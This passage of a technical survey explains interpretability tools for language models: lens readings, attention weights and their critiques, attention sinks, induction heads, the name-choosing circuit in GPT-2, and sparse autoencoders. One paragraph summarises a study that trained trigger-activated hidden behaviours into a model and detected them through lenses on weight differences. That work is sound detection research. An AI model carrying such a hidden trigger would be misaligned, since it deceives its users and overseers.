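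A list of words also leaves out how they relate, so a reading of "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether lens directions carry this information and found that intervening on them didn't change how models assigned concepts to roles. In two of three models, the same directions could still steer the model's output about the roles.

### Clearer readings in early layers

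Readings from early layers are often noise. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *R-lens* gives evidence that the lens itself causes part of the noise, so a noisy reading doesn't necessarily mean that early layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Its modified lens treats some nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers when computing slopes, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the modified lens returned "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original.

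"Japan" could just be an association with "sushi" that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers deleted the directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions. In nearly all models, deleting the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than deleting those from the Jacobian or logit lens. The R-lens did not give better readings in the smallest models.

The J++ lens of October 2026 includes this change and also tries to remove noisy positions from the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations at each layer, compute an average Jacobian for each group, and combine the results with learned weights. The weights mostly discard groups that produce poor readings. The J++ lens recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens, but the test favours it because its weights are fitted to bring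 out known intermediate concepts in labelled tasks.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran a more independent test in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, each appearing only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They then compared the model's weights before and after training and used lenses to turn the main differences into words. With the J++ lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The original Jacobian lens usually beat the logit lens within single layers, but rarely when they combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Both newer lenses gave mixed results when the researchers compared activations on ordinary text instead of weights.

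## Do attention weights show what the model relied on?

Probes and lenses read the activation at a single token position, while attention heads move information between positions. Researchers often display a head's attention weights as a heat map over the text and treat the most heavily weighted words as the ones the model relied on.

### What a head computes

At each position, a head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query q at position i and the key k at position j give a score, and a softmax over all available positions turns the scores into weights:

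α_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up vectors from those positions:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j).

Here f(x_j) is the value at position j after a fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps it to a vector that fits the residual stream. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what information it moves.

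A token's contribution therefore depends on its vector f(x) as well as its attention weight, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. Their contributions then have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the second token contributes more than twice as much as the first with a ninth of the attention.

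### "Attention is not explanation"

The best-known dispute about attention weights concerned models older than transformers. Most were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word while updating a running memory. An attention layer used its weights to average the LSTM's vectors for all the words, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. One of their models gave a film review a 1% probability of being positive and attended mainly to the word "waste". With all other parameters fixed, they found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave the same 1%. They repeated the search on datasets for classification, question answering and inference, looking for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's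 output by no more than 0.01. The weights they found were often almost as different as mathematically possible. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are strong evidence of the disease. For patients the model judged diabetic, changing the weights did change the output.

The weights also agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the word's input. The gradient's average rank correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processed each word separately, the range was 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that the agreement was poor because the LSTM mixes information across words. Its vector for "was" can contain information about every word in the review, including "waste", so shifting attention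 between the two words may lose very little.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, removing the largest weight left the decision unchanged more than 80% of the time. They then removed inputs in order of attention or gradient until the decision changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such an encoder, attention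 did about as well as the gradient or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text after training, so no model had learned to produce the alternative weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer.

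They also questioned some of the datasets, because a task that a model can do almost as well without learned attention is a poor test of whether attention explains the model's decisions. On one set of news articles, replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They succeeded on all four remaining datasets, although the weights differed less from the originals than those found by separate searches. To compare the quality of the weights, they used them in a simple network that processed each word without its neighbours. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

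| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, so they do pick out informative words. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four. But the LSTM that produced the alternative IMDb weights scored 0.905, about the same as the original model, so it must have used information that its attention weights on individual words don't show. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary attention learns something about the task, but weaker evidence that the weights show how a particular model reached its answer.

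Part of the disagreement is over the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that shows why the model made its prediction. They argue that if attention weights provide this, very different weights should give different predictions. Serrano and Smith also require faithfulness, but only to the importance of the attention layer's inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers ask only for a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people, and that several of these can coexist. They accept that alternative weights are a problem for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation. Anyone who wants to know what the model relied on needs faithfulness, but several sets of weights can be faithful if, for example, a review contains two negative phrases and either would have been enough for a negative prediction.

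### What carries over to transformers

Serrano and Smith did not test models with several heads or with attention between all the words of a text, so their numbers don't apply directly to transformers. The problem of mixing still applies, because after the first layer of a transformer, the activation at each position can contain information from other tokens. A weight on that position then no longer refers only to the word there.

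Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between this change and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

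A transformer has no single attention heat map, because each layer has many heads. The residual stream also carries information forward at each position, whatever the heads do. Averaging over heads is simpler but can hide important differences between them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that had been told not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These averages can't explain the different outcomes, though individual heads might have differed.

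### Two repairs

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, α‖f(x)‖, instead of the attention weight α alone, and tested this on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages, yet changing the weights on that marker hardly affects its predictions. The new measure explains this, because the marker's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger (rank correlation −0.69). BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The length of a word's vector correlated with the word's rarity at 0.75, while its attention weight showed almost no correlation (0.06).

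In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did. But length ignores direction, so it doesn't show when two long contributions point in opposite directions and cancel out. It also doesn't show what later layers do with the result. If a head in the three-number model wrote a large amount into b, its contribution would be long but wouldn't affect the answer, because the later layers overwrite b.

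Abnar and Zuidema addressed the mixing problem with attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers to the input tokens. For each layer, they average the heads' weights into one matrix W and mix it equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that stays in place:

A = ½W + ½I.

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers up to a given one, with later layers on the left, to get each input token's share of each position. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each token. On the verb task, the final layer's correlation with the blanking test rose from 0.29 for raw weights to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a version of DistilBERT trained to detect sentiment, the correlation with the gradient rose only slightly, from 0.09 for raw weights to 0.13 for rollout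 and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout is particularly unreliable in decoder-only models, where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Suppose the second of two tokens gives the first a weight of 0.8 at every layer. Rollout mixes the attention matrix equally with the identity matrix, so the first token's share is 0.4 after one layer. A second layer raises it to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and after ten layers it exceeds 0.99, even if the attention heads move almost no information from that token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this bias before using rollout on decoders.

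Rollout also gives the same result whichever output a researcher wants to explain. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to decoders by reading only the positions of a given answer. The adapted version scored 23.1 for average precision on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which alters the attention and measures the effect on the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but treats it as a description only of how attention spreads, not of how the model's activations change.

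### Attention sinks

In many language models, most heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that gets high attention despite having little relevant content, and reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and some other models. Someone who read these weights as importance would conclude that the models rely mostly on the start of the text.

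One reason sinks may be useful is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with no information to move still has to attend somewhere, and attending to a token with a short value vector has little effect on the head's output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually short value vectors. Its keys are short too, which should lower its attention scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which more than compensates.

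How the keys come to point that way seems to vary between models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the sink appears at around layer 2, where the first token's activation suddenly becomes much longer. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), after the layer where such a jump occurs, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input, so its keys are almost constant too. The paper attributes the sink to this loss of variation rather than to softmax.

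*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) used interventions to trace GPT-2's attention sink to three parts of the model: a constant added to the queries, the first MLP block's processing of position information, and the key matrix. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But other models that lack at least one of these parts still have sinks, so the GPT-2 mechanism can't be universal.

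Excluding the first token from a heat map doesn't always remove every sink, because punctuation and other tokens can also act as sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for tokens with a high attention weight and a short value vector, which is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT.

### Induction heads

Attention patterns are more useful as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head raises the score of "Sally".

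The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward, so the activation at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this record, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it to the output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. The attention pattern alone can't show whether a head meets the second condition, because that depends on what the head writes.

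Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. As evidence, they found that in models with at least two layers, these heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. One-layer models showed no such improvement, as expected if the mechanism needs heads in two layers. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which meant a single layer could carry out the mechanism. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

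The most direct evidence comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, where their evidence was correlational. Some heads in those models met the definition of an induction head and also did more abstract things, such as attending to the matching word in another language. But a few examples can't show how much in-context learning these heads explain.

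*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later ran the ablation on larger models, using artificial token sequences. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens no better than chance without their induction heads, and a model of 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

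### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the same combination of attention patterns and interventions to explain how GPT-2 small performs a whole task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

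Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a sentence containing three unrelated names, changing the input to only one later component at a time. This identified the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. They then looked at where those heads attended, searched for the earlier heads that influenced them, and repeated the process back through the model. The resulting circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads.

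| Type of head | Attends from | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
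| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers fail |

Name movers and negative name movers attend to the same name but have opposite effects on its score, which a heat map doesn't show. To see the difference, Wang and colleagues passed the activation at each name through a head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. For name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For negative name movers, 98% of the time the name was among the five tokens whose scores fell the most.

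The backup heads complicate ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that ordinarily contribute little to the answer took over. A researcher who saw only the small drop might conclude that the name movers don't matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout in training, but they did not test this.

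With every head outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares the two. For some sets of heads, chosen to make the gap as large as possible, they differed by up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit still leaves out something important. However, it did correctly predict that mentioning Mary a second time would cause more errors, because the model relies on detecting a repeated name. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%.

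Wang and colleagues thought that the signal the heads send about the repeated name gave its position. Later, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers and found that the model instead tracks whether the name came before or after "and".

### Why a head attends where it does

A heat map shows that a head attends to "Sally" but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer this by splitting the score into pairs of features. A sparse autoencoder first writes the activation at each of the two positions as a sum of feature directions d, with strengths f at the query position and g at the key position. Because the score multiplies the two activations together, it splits into one term for each pair:

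score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_i · W_QK d_j),

plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. W_QK combines the query and key matrices. If a pair's strengths are 2 and 3 and the last factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The softmax then makes the token's weight about 20 times larger relative to the others.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that carried "B" to the output attended to that option because of a "correct answer" feature there. When the researchers weakened this feature at B and added it at another option, the model chose the other option. They changed only the input to the heads' keys, so the effect went through the attention pattern.

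In a second example, the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They found that one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not match. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

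The backup problem appeared here too. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads so that these couldn't compensate. The method also explains only a token's score, not its final weight, which depends on the scores of all the other tokens. It also inherits the autoencoder's errors, which hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct in the question about the war. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) introduces a way to find interacting features without an autoencoder or any other training.

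Researchers have used patching to name many types of head, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists heads that compare numbers, suppress copying and retrieve facts from long texts. But a name based on one task can be too narrow. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at how heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku behave on ordinary text. One head, known from earlier work for measuring the width of a line, also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and linked the pieces of long words to each other. Even this description was incomplete, because the head responded strongly to years only up to 1986.

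Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a charity to the position of "a". Luger and colleagues had already found that the head attending to "a" tends to link places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, it attended most to the foreign city. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original text, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head had been responding to the Zambian features at that position, which can't be inferred from the word "a" itself.

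## How does a sparse autoencoder break an activation into features?

Several experiments described so far used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which uses a few of its latents to rebuild an activation. Like a lens, an SAE needs no labels. Researchers train it on many activations from one layer and hope that each latent's direction will represent a single concept.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths f, one for each latent:

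f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

Because of the ReLU, a latent is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength fᵢ by its direction dᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training adjusts all these parameters to lower a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty) on the total strength of the active latents. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

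An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has numbers. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, an SAE with only one latent per dimension could not give each feature its own latent. The GPT-2 SAEs used in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 latents for activations of 768 numbers, a ratio of roughly 43 to 1.

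With enough latents, an SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly without revealing any structure in it. For example, it could use 1,536 latents to copy the positive and negative parts of each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation. The sparsity penalty rules this out because about half of those latents would be active at once. Extreme sparsity can be just as uninformative. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but reveal no structure.

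### Four variants

The L1 penalty makes latents weaker than they should be, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose an activation is exactly s times one latent's direction, which has length 1. If the SAE gives that latent a strength of f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9.

ReLU adds to the problem when features overlap. In the circle of five features from the first section, the bias that removes the false readings of 0.31 also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. The decoder could compensate with longer directions only if every feature always had the same strength.

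Gao and colleagues avoided both problems with TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active latents, so the loss only has to include the reconstruction error. In the circle, TopK with k = 1 keeps the reading of 1 and drops both readings of 0.31. But every token gets k latents, no matter how complicated its activation is. A later version, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest latents across a batch of activations, so the number can vary from token to token.

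JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. Readings above θ pass through unchanged and all others become zero, so a threshold of 0.5 would also solve the problem in the circle. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combined this with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents regardless of strength. For a given activation, a tiny change in θ usually has no effect on the loss, so the slope is zero and can't show which way to move the threshold. The average loss over many activations does change, because a few readings lie close to the threshold, so the paper estimates the slope from readings in a narrow window around θ. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, and often slightly more accurately.

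As an SAE grows, the pressure for sparsity tends to replace general latents with specialised ones or leave gaps in what the general ones cover. Matryoshka SAEs address this by dividing the latents into nested sets, each of which has to rebuild the activation by itself. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used five sets, starting with the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and ending with all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions, so the earliest latents have to cover general concepts.

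With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations than BatchTopK (70% versus 72%), but it scored much lower on a standard measure of gaps in general latents (0.05 versus 0.49). *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the method doesn't fully solve these problems.

| Variant | How it limits active latents | Problem it addresses | Drawback |
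|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Penalises total strength | Makes sparsity easy to train | Understates strengths |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest | Shrinkage, and control over the number of active latents | Same number for every token |
| JumpReLU | Threshold for each latent, with a penalty on the number active | Shrinkage, with a number that varies by token | Training must approximate slopes |
| Matryoshka | Any of these, applied to nested sets | Loss of general latents in large SAEs | Slightly worse reconstruction, and about 50% more training time in Bussmann's tests |

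### Judging a trained SAE

Researchers usually report three measures. The first, also called L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. The second is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. The third is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation during a run.

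Explained variance and the rise in loss can rank SAEs in opposite orders. In the three-number model, suppose half the statements are true, c has a variance of 18, and a and b each have a variance of 1. An SAE that rebuilds only c explains 18/20, or 90%, of the variance. But it sets a to zero, so the probability of the right answer falls from 88% to 50% and the loss rises by 0.82 bits. An SAE that rebuilds only a and b explains 10% of the variance and leaves the output unchanged.

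The rise in loss is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. Some studies compare it with the increase caused by replacing the activation with zeros. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 avoided 98.2% of that increase. But zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated that a model would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE in place.

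None of these measures tests whether people can understand the latents or whether the latents' names are right. In the technical paper for *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have not agreed on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

### The part an SAE leaves out

Every activation equals its reconstruction plus a remainder r:

h = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ + r.

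The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% in the remainder.

Rare concepts are probably some of what is missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, an SAE was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text exceeded roughly one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents. Templeton and colleagues thought that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them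 all with existing methods would take far more compute than training the model had.

Making an SAE larger may not eliminate its reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to reconstruction error against the number of latents, the fit was much better if they assumed that some error would always remain. This remaining error could be noise or structure that a sum of a few directions can't express. McDougall and colleagues list the search for such "truly non-linear features" as an open problem.

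The remainder limits what a researcher can conclude when no relevant latent is active. For example, the model may represent deception in the remainder or in a combination of other latents, even if no latent related to deception is active. In an example of such a combination from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

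The remainder also complicates ablation. If a researcher replaces an activation with its reconstruction and then removes a latent, the output reflects both changes. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* avoids this by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the original activation and leaving the remainder in place, as Tiwari and colleagues did. But the remainder may contain more of the same concept, so the ablation can make the concept look less important than it is. This could be a serious problem when the reconstruction misses most of the information a probe uses, as it did in Tiwari and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B.

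### The three-number model under an SAE

For a true statement, the middle state is (1, 1, c). An SAE could rebuild the first two numbers with separate latents for a and b, each with strength 1, or with a single latent of strength √2 and direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Both reconstructions are exact. But the single latent has a total strength of about 1.41 instead of 2, and only one latent is active instead of two. Every form of sparsity described above therefore favours it. (Latents can't have negative strengths, so false statements need another latent in the opposite direction.)

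The combined latent is active on every true statement and no false one, so a researcher would reasonably label it "true". Ablating it seems to confirm that the model uses it:

| Removed from a true statement | Middle state | Output margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, c) | 2 |
| The whole latent | (0, 0, c) | 0 |
| Only the part along a | (0, 1, c) | 0 |
| Only the part along b | (1, 0, c) | 2 |

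The latent passes the ablation test, although half of its direction has no effect on the output. The last two rows show this, but a researcher who had only the SAE would have no reason to split the latent that way. McDougall and colleagues added the model's output to the training loss in a final stage for some of their SAEs. That wouldn't help here, because the combined latent already reproduces both the activation and the output perfectly.

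Data in which a and b sometimes disagree would help, though the SAE might still not learn separate latents for them. If all four combinations of signs occurred, an SAE could use one latent for each combination and keep only one active at a time, whereas separate latents for a and b would need two active at once. Bussmann and colleagues describe the same effect with colours and shapes, where an SAE may learn "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". The researcher could still test whether b matters by replacing the latent for (1, 1) with the one for (1, −1). The margin would stay at 2, showing that the sign of b doesn't affect it.

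### Steering a latent

One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on the names of computer functions that add numbers. It was active even when a function added by calling another function, but not when the other function multiplied. To test the latent's effect, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude normally answered 2. When they fixed the latent at five times its highest observed strength, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

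This supports the label better than examples of text that activate the latent, because the researchers chose the label before the intervention and the result matched it. Like any steering result, it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the latent. Evidence that it does came from a separate analysis, in which the latent was among the ten with the largest estimated effects on the answer when the model ran code containing an addition. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic later described its steering experiments on this model as qualitative.

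### From one layer to whole families of models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer, which left it unclear whether it would work on large models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The share of dead latents, meaning those that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

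A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of the latents were dead. They kept that share low by initializing each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction, and by adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error.

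Outside researchers can't run experiments inside Claude or GPT-4, so much independent work uses open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, has SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, separate SAEs read the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, with a target of between 10 and 150 active at a time. The SAEs combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. The collection also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. This makes it easier to trace how latents in one layer affect those in another. Even so, the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made basic research on tools such as SAEs a lower priority.

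Several designs change what an SAE has to rebuild or how its directions are organised. *ReSAE* (2026) uses regression to predict a layer's activation from an earlier layer's and trains the SAE only on the prediction error, so that the SAE doesn't encode the same information again. *VASAE* (2026) names latent directions by tying them to tokens in the vocabulary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces the number of parameters.

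The turn-averaged SAE is meant for long conversations, where an ordinary SAE produces a separate list of latents for every token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the activations over each user or assistant turn in Qwen2.5-7B and trained an SAE on the averages. Each turn then has about 128 active latents, regardless of its length. Averaging also removes details that vary from word to word and keeps what the words have in common.

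In one example, an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. Der and colleagues compared the two SAEs on 2,000 turns, using labels Claude wrote for the latents. A language model judge chose the turn-averaged SAE's list of labels as the fuller description 79.7% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten using only the labels, it was correct 95.0% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 73.9% with the turn-averaged one.

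The turn-averaged SAE can't replace an ordinary one for studying individual tokens. On single-token activations, its squared error was 1.8 times the activations' average squared length, so an output of all zeros would have been more accurate.

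## Do sparse autoencoder features belong to the model or to the method?

An SAE's latents depend on the model's activations and on the researcher's choices, such as the number of latents, the strength of the sparsity constraint and the random seed. If latents are units that the model itself computes with, they should stay much the same when those choices change, but they often differ considerably.

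### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one for letters in such strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues also saw it in Claude 3 Sonnet, where their smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

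Splitting can be useful, since few people would have thought to look for the third base64 latent. But it means we can't use an SAE to determine how many features a model has for San Francisco. Larger SAEs don't reach indivisible units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first one. The second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

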